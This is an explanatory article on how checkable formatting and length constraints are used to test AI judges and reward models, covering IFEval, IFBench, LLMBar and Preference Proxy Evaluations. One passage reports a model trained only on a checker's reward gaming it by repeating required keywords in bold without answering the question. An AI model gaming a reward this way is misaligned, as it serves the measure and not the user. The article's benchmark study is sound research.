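# Testing AI judges with formatting and length constraints that a program can check

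## How a program can label a test for a judge

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares the responses of other models. Some judges are general-purpose language models, like those behind ChatGPT, that are prompted to grade. Others are reward models, which developers train on examples of better and worse responses to score new ones, usually with a single number and no written reasoning. Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with answers known to be right. People normally supply those answers, but a short program can do so for a narrow class of requirements, such as "at most 100 words" or "answer in JSON" (a strict format for structured data).

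A reward model learns from prompts that each come with two responses, one marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected". Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the probability that y₁ is the chosen response is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

and training adjusts the scores until the chosen responses in the data come out as probable. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of two points means 88%.

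The best-known use of these scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several drafts or to throw out weak training data. Prompted judges do much of the same work. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) reports that the developers of Llama 3 had an earlier version of the model select the best completions. Prompted judges also replace human graders in comparisons between two finished models. So a judge that misses broken word limits will misgrade today's models and will probably also help to train models that break word limits.

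The most direct test of a reward model would be to train a language model with it and see how good the result is. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. The usual substitute is a set of gold labels, which are answers treated as correct for the test. These are most often human preferences, according to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Human labels cost less than a training run but are still expensive. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) spent about $15,000 on a test with 842 instructions, or roughly $18 an instruction. They used 22 annotators, two for each response they labelled. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made about 3,000 judgements on legal work, and the researchers valued their time at $48,500. An oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric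 Match* (2026). A program that counts words costs practically nothing to run and gives the same answer every time.

### IFEval and its checkers

The programs come from IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) to measure how well language models follow instructions. Human graders are slow and expensive, and other researchers can't easily reproduce their verdicts. A grading model may be wrong. So IFEval uses neither, and includes only requirements that a simple, deterministic program can decide, such as "write 450 to 500 words" but not "write with a funny tone". A requirement of this sort is a checkable constraint, and the program that decides it is a checker.

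IFEval has 25 kinds of checkable constraint. Some set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require a keyword, forbid one, or set how often a letter must appear. The rest include required formats (JSON, a title in double angle brackets, an exact number of bullet points), rules about capitals, a ban on commas, and a required closing phrase. Most are templates with slots, so "at most {N} words" yields many constraints.

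Zhou and colleagues built 541 prompts from these templates. They appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base prompt. They then used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and then to rephrase the rest, so that a model being tested could not do well by recognising one stock wording. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

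Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a version of the benchmark in a public library of AI tests, gives a typical prompt, which asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The prompt comes with an identifier for each of the three constraints, and each identifier points to a small function. One function looks for commas, another counts highlighted passages and a third counts words. No function checks whether the response summarises the page, so a response about football would pass if it met the three constraints.

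A program that checks for exact text can fail a response that follows the instruction. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks break the string match and the checker reports a failure that no human reader would. They therefore score every response twice. Strict checking tests the response as written. Loose checking also tests copies with the asterisks for bold and italics removed, the first line removed (to skip "Sure, here it is:"), the last line removed (to skip "Hope it helps."), or any combination of these edits. Including the original, this makes eight versions, and the constraint counts as met if any of them passes.

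Loose checking can instead pass responses that break a constraint. A response over its word limit may fall under it once the first line is removed, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. The two scores were close on the models they tested. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict checking and 79.3% under loose checking, while Google's smaller PaLM 2 S did so in 43.1% and 47.0%. Scores are higher when each constraint is counted separately (83.6% for GPT-4 under strict checking), because missing one constraint no longer fails the whole prompt. Some of the checkers are also faulty. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found a prompt about the "#" sign whose checker accepted only letters.

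### IFBench and the problem of familiar constraints

IFEval became the standard test of its kind, but within two years it no longer distinguished between models. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) note that many leading models scored above 80%, including small models with as few as two billion parameters. They suspected that developers had trained their models on synthetic examples of IFEval's 25 constraints, and that the models had overfit to those constraints instead of learning to follow constraints in general.

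To find out, they wrote 58 new checkable constraints, collecting some from users of language models and devising others to cover basic skills like counting and copying. They attached these to unpublished prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and human annotators confirmed that each constraint suited its prompt. The resulting test, IFBench, has 300 prompts. Its constraints are odder than IFEval's. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, another forbids consecutive words with the same first letter, and a third requires at least ten palindromes of five letters or more. (The makers of a system called RewardAgent gave the same name to a separate test of judges that year.)

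Scores were much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, got 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench, where GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the gap as overfitting, but part of it must be due to difficulty, since ten palindromes are harder to write than a paragraph without commas. They have clearer evidence from an experiment within IFEval. They trained a model on IFEval's templates but filled the slots with numbers from outside the test's range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test uses 1 to 20. That model did consistently worse on IFEval than models whose training numbers covered the test's range. If a model had learned to count sentences, the numbers used in training would presumably make little difference.

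Models have since caught up. The highest score listed on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, as of November 2026, is 83.3%. The episode still matters for tests of judges, because a judge built on a model that has seen thousands of IFEval-style examples may do well on those 25 constraints and badly on one it hasn't seen.

### One pair from start to finish

Using a checker to test a judge takes one more step. In an invented example, a language model writes two responses to this prompt: "Why does bread go stale? Answer in at most 40 words, include the word 'starch', and give exactly two bullet points, each on its own line and starting with an asterisk."

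```
Response A
* Bread stales mainly because its starch slowly recrystallises
  after baking, which makes the crumb firm.
* Cold speeds this up, so a loaf keeps better in a bread bin
  than in a fridge.
```

Response B
* Bread stales mainly because its starch slowly recrystallises
  after baking, releasing water and making the crumb firm and dry,
  even when the loaf is well wrapped.
* Cold speeds this up, so a loaf keeps better in a bread bin
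  than in a fridge, while freezing nearly stops it.
```

The checker needs only a few lines:

```
obeys(response):
    words   = every run of letters in response, in lower case
    bullets = every line of response that starts with "* "
    return count(words) <= 40
       and "starch" is in words
       and count(bullets) == 2

if obeys(A) and not obeys(B):    chosen = A, rejected = B
elif obeys(B) and not obeys(A):  chosen = B, rejected = A
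else:                            discard the pair
```

Response A has 32 words and passes. Response B has the keyword and both bullets but fails because it has 48 words. A is therefore labeled better without anyone reading either response. This label depends on strict checking. IFEval's loose rule tests each constraint separately on edited copies of a response, and a copy of B without its last line has 26 words. Under that rule, B would also pass all three constraints, and the pair would be useless.

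The judge does not have access to the checker. If it is a prompted language model, it gets the prompt and both responses in random order, with a question such as "Which response follows the instruction better? Reply with 1 or 2." If it is a reward model, it scores each response on its own, and the verdict is correct if A's score is higher. Pyatkin and colleagues made training data in much the same way. For each of 31,751 prompts, they paired a response that met every constraint with one that failed at least one.

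A is not necessarily better than B just because A obeys the constraint and B does not. B is the fuller answer, and some readers would overlook its eight extra words. Test builders can at least instruct a prompted judge to put obedience first. A reward model only returns a number, so if B scores higher, they can't tell whether the model failed to detect the length violation or detected it but gave more weight to the extra detail. To reduce this ambiguity, they keep the two responses alike in other respects. Malik and colleagues, for instance, checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not made the response worse in other ways.

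### Constraints, tone and relevance

Here is another response to the bread prompt:

```
Response C
* Starch comes from wheat, maize, rice and potatoes.
* Bakers have made bread for thousands of years.
```

Response C has 16 words, the keyword and two bullets, so it passes the checker, but it doesn't explain why bread goes stale. If we pair C with B, the program will label C the better response.

C meets the checkable constraints but lacks semantic adherence, meaning that it doesn't answer the question. Real models produce responses like this. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models with the checker's verdict as the only reward. One of those models then got a word problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, with instructions to include certain keywords, reach a minimum length and highlight sections. It repeated the required keywords in bold, over and over. Responses that answer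 the question but break a constraint are just as easy to find. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page shows a response to a prompt that asked about air chemistry on a rural night and required ten palindromes. The response explains sensibly that little ozone forms without sunlight, but its list includes "Able" and "A level", which aren't palindromes.

After the constraint training, the IFBench score of a version of Tülu rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the responses against the prompts with the constraints removed, and the model from before the training got the higher ratings. They then changed the reward so that a response that met its constraints earned a bonus if a general reward model also scored it above a threshold, and a deduction if not.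 AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, while IFBench fell to about 30%. The checker and the reward model were evidently measuring different qualities, and training for one had not produced the other.

A judge may also have to decide a third kind of question. Suppose the bread prompt had asked for a cheerful tone. This constraint needs judgement, because no short program can settle whether a response is cheerful, but it is still about how the answer reads. Response A explains staleness without being cheerful, and Response C would not explain it even if it were cheerful.

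Tone and relevance are easy to lump together because a program can check neither, and much of the literature sorts requirements by whether a program can check them. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) divides constraints into "hard" ones that a script can verify and "soft" ones that need human judgement. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a language model to check style and content together. This division makes sense for building a grader but works poorly for testing a judge, because a judge may earn a good score on "soft constraints" entirely by recognising a formal register, which shows little about whether it would catch Response C. RewardBench 2 is more useful here because it has separate sets of items for checkable constraints (Precise IF) and off-topic responses (Focus).

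### Pairs, best-of-4 items and single verdicts

The bread example is a pair, with one chosen and one rejected response to the same instruction. A judge that guesses at random gets 50% of pairs right. RewardBench 2 mostly uses best-of-4 items, which have one chosen response and three rejected ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly for its lower baseline, which leaves more room between a weak judge's score and random guessing.

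For a per-constraint verdict, the judge gets one response and one named constraint ("Does this response have at most 40 words?") and answers yes or no, without comparing responses. This avoids the problem with the bread pair, where a judge might see the violation and still prefer the longer answer. However, the score a judge can get by guessing depends on how common each answer is. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) allows three verdicts, "yes", "partial" and "no", on constraints that range from word counts to style. Of its 653 gold labels, 555 are "yes", 65 are "no" and 33 are "partial". A judge that always answers "yes" would therefore score 85%, and one that guesses at random in the same proportions as the gold labels would score 73%, compared with 33% for choosing each verdict with equal probability.

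Lee and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the judge's scores on the three labels. Each label's score combines the share of its cases that the judge found with the share of the judge's uses of that label that were correct. The judge that always answers "yes" gets a macro-F1 of 0.31.

For pairs and best-of-4 items there is a simpler remedy, which rescales accuracy so that guessing comes out at zero and perfection at one:

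$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

*None of the Others* (2025) corrects multiple-choice exam scores for chance by subtracting chance from accuracy and dividing by one minus chance, where chance is one divided by the number of options. With this formula, an accuracy of 70% becomes 0.40 on pairs and 0.60 on best-of-4 items, and accuracy below chance gives a negative score. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, has the same form but estimates chance from how often each rater uses each label. Two annotators for IF-RewardBench initially agreed on 92% of their labels, but their kappa was 0.67.

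*Reliability without Validity* (2026) argues that reports of a judge's reliability should lead with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In its results, the average gap between raw agreement and kappa was 38.6 percentage points on one benchmark and 10.2 on another, so raw percentages from different tests can't be compared directly.

Corrected scores aren't quite comparable either, because the formula corrects for guessing but not for the difficulty of the task. Suppose a reward model's scores for obedient and disobedient responses are independent and follow bell curves of equal width with different averages. If it gets 70% of pairs right, it will get only about 47% of best-of-4 items right, because the obedient response has to outscore three disobedient ones instead of one. The corrected scores are 0.40 and 0.29, even though the reward model and the kind of mistake are the same.

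## LLMBar: responses that answer a different question

A program can't detect that Response C never explains why bread goes stale, so a test of semantic adherence needs human labels. Zeng, Yu and colleagues built such a test, LLMBar, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). *RubricEval* (2026) describes it as the first test of judges on instruction following. Each of its 419 pairs has one response that does what the instruction asks and one that doesn't, although the bad response is often longer, better formatted or more engaging.

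Zeng and colleagues wanted labels that don't depend on taste. In two earlier collections of human preferences, AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench, annotators agreed with each other on only 66% and 63% of pairs, while random choices would agree on 50%. Some of those pairs have no right answer. For example, one AlpacaFarm instruction asks for a yes-or-no question, and the two responses are "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The first is labelled as better, but a judge that prefers the second hasn't made a mistake.

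LLMBar's Natural set has 100 pairs from AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², a compilation of 15 preference datasets. Zeng and colleagues read each pair they sampled, discarded those like the lunch example and fixed others. In one pair they fixed, the instruction asked for an inversion of "The trees were covered with snow." One response negated the sentence and the other swapped the trees and the snow. Zeng and colleagues reworded the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and replaced the second response with "Covered with snow were the trees", which became the preferred one.

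### Four ways to make a tempting wrong answer

The other 319 pairs form the Adversarial set, which has four subsets. The largest, Neighbor (134 pairs), relies on a response that somebody wrote for a similar instruction:

1. Take an instruction I from a dataset D of instructions and responses, such as "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4."
2. Find the instruction I′ in D that is most similar to I, while ignoring any whose similarity reaches a threshold ε:

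$$I' = \underset{I'' \in D,\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'')$$

3. Use the dataset's own response to I′ as the rejected response. Its author is a relatively strong model (ChatGPT or OpenAI's older text-davinci-003) or, in one dataset, a person.
4. Have a weaker model, a version of LLaMA with seven billion parameters, respond to I. This is the chosen response.

Similarity is the cosine between the two instructions' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Without the threshold, the search might return a paraphrase of I, and a response to the paraphrase would also be a correct response to I. For the cube, the search returned "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" The rejected response explains the general formula, 6s², but doesn't give the cube's surface area as a number. Malik and colleagues later followed this method for the off-topic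 responses in RewardBench 2.

For GPTInst (92 pairs), GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction and ChatGPT responded to it. In one pair, the instruction is to explain what "smaller fish to fry" means, but the rejected response explains "bigger fish to fry". GPT-4 usually swapped one phrase for a related one, so these pairs are less varied than Neighbor's.

For the 47 pairs in GPTOut, Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly for a response that looked right but wasn't helpful, without using a second instruction. Most attempts failed because the response was either correct or obviously bad. In one pair they kept, the user wants a nickname. The rejected response offers "Nickname", while the chosen one is a request for an interesting fact to work from.

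The researchers themselves wrote the last 46 pairs, the Manual subset. In one, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The chosen response is "There was an independence referendum." The rejected one is a paragraph about Catalonia's language, economy and independence movement that doesn't mention the referendum.

So LLMBar tests more than whether a judge notices a change of question. Neighbor and GPTInst, which make up 226 of the 319 adversarial pairs, come closest to testing only that.

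### Filtering and checking the pairs

To keep only difficult pairs, Zeng and colleagues had four ChatGPT-based judges compare each candidate pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair. They dropped a pair if most of its verdicts favoured the intended response.

A filter like this also tends to keep pairs with wrong labels. In the cube example, the weaker model answered 144, but the correct answer is 96, so ChatGPT would have been right to reject it. Zeng and colleagues inspected every pair that passed the filter, so they caught the error and replaced the number by hand.

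To check the quality of the labels, two of the paper's authors who hadn't curated the set each labeled the same 80 randomly chosen pairs. They agreed on 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones, or 94% overall. Each person's accuracy is probably higher than their rate of agreement. If both were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 95% agreement on the adversarial pairs would mean that each was right about 97% of the time.

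A few LLMBar labels are still doubtful. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on several benchmarks, including one that contains LLMBar pairs, and flagged items where stronger models were more likely to reject the official answer. They flagged 4.0% to 6.7% of items in the LLMBar subsets, compared with 17.8% of a set of hard pairs from MT-Bench. Across all the benchmarks, 81% of flagged items had a wrong label or no clear best answer. Some of the doubtful LLMBar labels result from how the pairs were built. A Neighbor label favours the response to the right instruction even if that response is made up, and a GPTInst rewrite can be so close to the original instruction that both responses are reasonable.

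### GPT-4's results in 2023

GPT-4 was the strongest judge that Zeng and colleagues tested. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the accuracy. The adversarial score is the unweighted average of its accuracy on the four subsets.

| GPT-4's prompt | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5% | 64.2% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.0% | 73.1% |
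| With rules | 95.5% | 78.7% | 86.4% | 77.7% | 80.4% | 80.8% |
| With rules, criteria and a reference answer | 96.0% | 85.4% | 89.7% | 72.3% | 83.7% | 82.8% |

The plain prompt asks only which response is better for the instruction. The rules tell the judge to consider first whether a response carries out the instruction precisely, and only then its helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. They also say that a response shouldn't contain more or less than the instruction asks for. For the last row, GPT-4 first wrote its own answer to the instruction and up to three questions to ask about any response, then used both to compare the responses.

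The rules added 14.5 points on Neighbor and almost 10 on GPTInst, but only about one on GPTOut. A few sentences of rules can't have taught GPT-4 to understand the instructions better, so it must often have been able to tell that a response answered another question and preferred it anyway for its detail or polish. With the rules in place, asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before the verdict lowered the adversarial score from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often favored the more polished response in these explanations.

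Weaker judges did much worse than guessing on the adversarial pairs. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT scored 79.0% on natural pairs and 32.0% on adversarial ones, including 17.9% on Neighbor. Its adversarial score is unfairly low because the filter selected pairs that ChatGPT got wrong. But LLaMA-2-70B, which had no part in the filtering, scored 32.6%, and two reward models from AlpacaFarm scored 31.1% and 38.0%. Scores this far below chance mean that these judges preferred the response that ignored the instruction.

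### A harder set made from checkable constraints

Zeng and colleagues also looked for tasks that GPT-4 would fail even with a good prompt. One of the sets they built for this, Constraint, has 89 pairs and uses checkable constraints.

Each pair consisted of a response from the same weak LLaMA model and the dataset's own, usually better-written response to the same instruction. A program then searched for a constraint that the weak response happened to meet and the better one broke. The nine kinds of constraint include an exact number of words or sentences, a required or forbidden word or letter, a fixed last word, and fixed words at given positions, such as "eggs" as the eighth word. The final prompt calls the constraint the first priority and allows the response to sacrifice factuality, coherence or helpfulness to meet it. People only had to select pairs in which the instruction and responses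 made sense.

The table compares judges that all used the rules.

| Judge | Neighbor | Adversarial | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.7% | 80.8% | 46.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 62.7% | 65.2% | 19.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 24.6% | 37.1% | 21.3% |
| ChatGPT | 19.4% | 30.6% | 28.1% |

Neighbor and Constraint are fairly comparable because their responses came from the same weak model and the same kinds of dataset. In Neighbor, the better-written response answers the wrong question, while in Constraint it answers the right question but breaks a formal requirement. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were far better at judging the Neighbor pairs. The gap is especially striking because Zeng and colleagues filtered the Neighbor pairs for difficulty but describe no such filtering for Constraint.

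It seems more likely that GPT-4 often failed to detect that a response had the wrong number of words or contained a forbidden letter than that it detected these violations and still chose the better-written response. Results on Negation, another of the harder sets, count against the second explanation. Its instructions ask for a deliberately unhelpful response, so the judge has to choose the worse one. GPT-4 did so 97.5% of the time, compared with 20.3% for ChatGPT.

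Better prompting helped little on Constraint. When GPT-4 first wrote its own criteria and reference answer, it reached 55.6% accuracy, only about one standard error above guessing for a set of 89 pairs. The same prompt raised its accuracy from 21.3% to 93.5% on two-digit additions in base 9, where the rejected response added in base 10 but claimed to use base 9. A sum has one right answer, so a judge can work it out and compare. Writing its own 23-word response presumably doesn't help a judge count the words in another one.

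### Later judges

By late 2024 the best judges had improved moderately on LLMBar. In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested 38 language models with a prompt by Zeng and colleagues. On the adversarial pairs, GPT-4o scored 84.5% and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 88.6%. The open model Llama 3.1 405B scored 83.1%, or 87.8% with a reference answer from GPT-4o. Reward models had caught up, with Nemotron-4-340B at 84.6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of the model behind ChatGPT, still scored only 36.4%, though it got 82.5% of the natural pairs right.

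The choice of prompt still mattered a lot. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the judging prompt from AlpacaEval, its score on adversarial pairs fell from 84.5% to 70.2%. They also had 25 open models compare the responses on several aspects of quality, one at a time, before deciding. This raised the average score on natural pairs from 74.7% to 77.1% but cut the average on adversarial pairs from 53.5% to 42.3%. A fluent response to the wrong question can win on most aspects of quality, so a judge that adds them up may choose it.

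LLMBar still separates small judges, though Wen and colleagues now describe it as close to saturation, meaning that it no longer separates strong ones well. In *VERA* (October 2026), Xu, Razak and colleagues reported adversarial scores for two Qwen3 models that they had trained as judges on about 100,000 labelled comparisons. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.1% and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 55.0%. Further training with their own method raised these scores to 65.0% and 70.2%, still below GPT-4's 2023 score with a plain prompt.

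The smaller judge's confidence was also a poor guide to its mistakes on LLMBar. Xu and colleagues measured how often a correct verdict came with higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 50% means that confidence carries no information. The figure was 47% for the confidence the judge stated in words. For the probability it assigned to its verdict, the figure was 58% on LLMBar and 80% on RewardBench 2. Discarding the judge's least confident verdicts would therefore remove few of its mistakes about off-topic responses.

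### The human work behind the labels

Wen and colleagues spent about $2.50 per response on IF-RewardBench, mostly on labelling by students. At that rate, LLMBar's 838 responses would cost around $2,100. This is probably an underestimate, because researchers did the work for LLMBar, and it leaves out the candidates they discarded and the instructions and responses they rewrote.

A checker would save people the work of establishing which response is right, though they would still have to confirm that a prompt makes sense. The Neighbor method already provides a provisional label without extra work, since it treats the response to the original instruction as better, but someone still had to notice the wrong answer in the cube example.

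## Preference Proxy Evaluations: one model's answers sorted by a checker

A checker can also save people from having to write tempting wrong answers, as long as a model makes enough mistakes of its own. In Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a test that Frick and colleagues built to compare reward models, a model responds to the same IFEval prompt 32 times. The checkers separate the responses that pass from those that fail, and the judge has to tell them apart.

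IFEval supplies one of five such sets in PPE. The others come from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MBPP-Plus (short Python programs). For these, a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code. PPE also includes 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models.

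### From 32 responses to five pairs

Frick and colleagues gave each of four models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) its own random selection of 500 IFEval prompts. They began every prompt with a sentence saying it was extremely important to follow all instructions exactly, so that a judge would know what mattered most. Each model wrote 16,000 responses, 32 for each of its prompts, and the checkers marked every response pass or fail.

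Frick and colleagues dropped prompts where all 32 responses got the same mark, because a judge would have nothing to choose between. They also generally dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses passed, leaving those with 4 to 28 passes. The lower limit mainly makes sense for multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess the right letter after nonsensical reasoning. It makes less sense for IFEval, because a response that stays under 40 words by luck has still followed the instruction.

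They then aimed to keep 128 prompts per model, or 512 in all, with all 32 responses to each. From each prompt's responses, they drew five pairs, each with one passing and one failing response in random order. If 20 responses to the bread prompt passed and 12 failed, they would draw five of the 240 possible pairs.

This produces about 2,560 IFEval pairs, compared with 89 in LLMBar's Constraint set, and nobody had to label them. An accuracy near 60% has a standard error of one to two percentage points, depending on how similar the five pairs from each prompt are. PPE's filter selects prompts that the responding model sometimes gets wrong, without using judges' verdicts, whereas LLMBar's adversarial filter selected pairs that ChatGPT misjudged.

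### Natural errors in a similar style

Most of the bad responses in LLMBar are deliberate, because somebody changed the instruction or asked for a misleading answer. Frick and colleagues worry that such errors differ from those a reward model encounters in training, where it scores many attempts by one model at the same prompt. A failure there may be a small slip, such as writing 48 words instead of 40. Sampling 32 responses from one model produces errors of this kind.

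Using two responses from the same model also removes some shortcuts. If GPT-4o mini had written the passing response and Llama 3 8B the failing one, a judge could do well by recognising the stronger writer. Two responses from GPT-4o mini usually have similar vocabulary, layout and knowledge, so a judge can infer less from style about which one passed.

PPE tests one remaining shortcut, length, with a baseline that always prefers the longer response. The baseline agrees with 57% of the human votes on instruction-following prompts but gets only 52% of the IFEval pairs right, which is close to guessing. Length can still help predict correctness when one model writes all the answers. On the Python pairs the same baseline scored 31%, so the shorter program was usually correct.

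Neither response has a built-in advantage in style, so a judge that overlooks the violation should score near 50%, whereas the weak judges on LLMBar scored far below that. If a judge notices the violation in some pairs, always acts on it, and guesses in the rest, the share of violations it notices equals its chance-corrected score. Under these assumptions, a judge with an accuracy of 62% noticed the violation in 24% of pairs.

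### Scores in 2024

Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models, plus three language models with two judging prompts each. These 15 judges scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on the IFEval pairs. The table shows some of them.

| Judge | IFEval pairs | MATH pairs |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B (reward model) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Nemotron-4-340B (reward model) | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 0.62 | 0.79 |
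| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini, Arena-Hard prompt | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, AlpacaEval prompt | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Length baseline | 0.52 | 0.50 |

All 15 judges scored higher on MATH than on IFEval, by between 2 points (Nemotron) and 28 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Arena-Hard prompt). Scores on GPQA were about as low as on IFEval, but GPQA's questions are hard even for people with scientific training, whereas IFEval's include constraints anyone can check, such as the number of bullet points.

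The Arena-Hard prompt has the judge write its own answer before it compares the responses. Switching from the AlpacaEval prompt to this one raised Claude's accuracy on MATH by 23 points and GPT-4o mini's by 17, but neither gained more than a point on IFEval. GPT-4 had shown the same pattern on LLMBar, with a larger gain on sums in base 9 than on checkable constraints.

Reward models, which can't write anything before they give a score, did slightly better than prompted judges on IFEval (an average of 60% against 57%) and slightly worse on MATH (70% against 72%). The best judge on IFEval was one of the smallest. So whatever made Claude 3.5 Sonnet good at judging mathematics didn't help it much in judging formal requirements.

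Some of the gap may come from the pairs. A wrong solution in MATH ends in a wrong answer, but an IFEval response fails if it misses any constraint, even by a single word. If a model tends to write about 300 words when the minimum is 300, its passing and failing responses will be almost the same length. MATH also tests correctness rather than semantic adherence, since a wrong solution usually still addresses the problem. PPE therefore can't show whether judges are better at noticing an off-topic response than a broken constraint.

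### Best-of-K curves

A developer who uses a reward model to choose among several drafts only cares about the draft that it ranks first. Pair accuracy doesn't measure this directly, because it gives every pair the same weight. PPE therefore adds a best-of-K curve. For each K from 1 to 32, the test takes K random responses to a prompt, finds the one that the reward model scores highest, and records how often that response passes the checker:

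$$\text{score}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{S_K}\left[\,g\left(\underset{s \in S_K}{\arg\max}\ \hat{R}(s)\right)\right]$$

Here S_K is the random set of K responses, R̂(s) is the reward model's score for response s, and g(s) is 1 if s passes and 0 if it fails.

Suppose that a prompt has six responses, of which three pass, and that two reward models rank them from best to worst as follows:

- Model X: pass, pass, fail, fail, fail, pass
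- Model Y: fail, pass, pass, pass, fail, fail

There are nine ways to pair a passing response with a failing one. Each model ranks the passing response higher in six of them, so both have a pair accuracy of 67%. Their best-of-K curves are very different.

| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 60% | 80% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Model Y | 50% | 60% | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
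| Perfect judge | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At K = 3, there are 20 possible sets of three responses. Y picks the failing response it ranks first in the ten sets that include it, and a passing response in the other ten. The curves of X and Y are the same up to K = 2 because a choice between two responses depends only on pair accuracy. Beyond that, Y's curve falls because a larger set is more likely to include the response Y overrates.

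A falling curve is a warning for training, because a language model that finds a kind of response the reward model overrates will learn to produce more of it. Frick and colleagues went up to K = 32 partly because picking the best of 32 responses shifts a model's output about as far from its starting point as common RLHF methods do. They summarise each curve by its highest point, its value at K = 32, and its average squared distance from a perfect judge's curve. Since g is either 0 or 1, this last number is how often the reward model picked a failing response when a passing one was available, averaged over all values of K.

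On IFEval, InternLM2-7B had the highest best-of-K score, 0.66, and the length baseline had the lowest, 0.54. A perfect judge would reach 1.00, because at least one of the 32 responses to every prompt passes. A developer who used InternLM2-7B to filter drafts would still get a response that broke a constraint about a third of the time. The reward models rank in a similar order on pairs, so the curves add little to the ranking here. Prompted judges have no best-of-K scores because they can't easily compare 32 responses at once.

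### What the scores predicted after training

To find out which scores matter in practice, Frick and colleagues carried out the expensive experiment that PPE is meant to replace. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model:

1. They collected 8,000 prompts, of which 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH. Llama wrote 16 responses to each.
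2. The reward model scored all 16. Its favourite became the chosen response, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one.
3. They trained Llama on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely without a separate reinforcement learning stage.
4. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained models and three untrained ones without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, which Frick and colleagues turned into ratings.

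Of the new models, the one trained with the reward model Athene-RM-70B had the highest rating, 1216, and the one trained with Nemotron had the lowest, 1172. The original Llama 3.1 8B had 1178, so some reward models brought no measurable benefit.

Accuracy on the IFEval pairs predicted these ratings poorly. Calculated from the published figures for the nine reward models, the correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for accuracy on MATH. Frick and colleagues also found MATH to be the best single predictor among the five sets. Nemotron had the second-highest IFEval accuracy but produced the lowest-rated model, while Athene-RM-8B scored only 0.57 on IFEval and produced the second-highest-rated model. Without Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had the lowest IFEval accuracy, the IFEval correlation would be slightly negative (−0.17).

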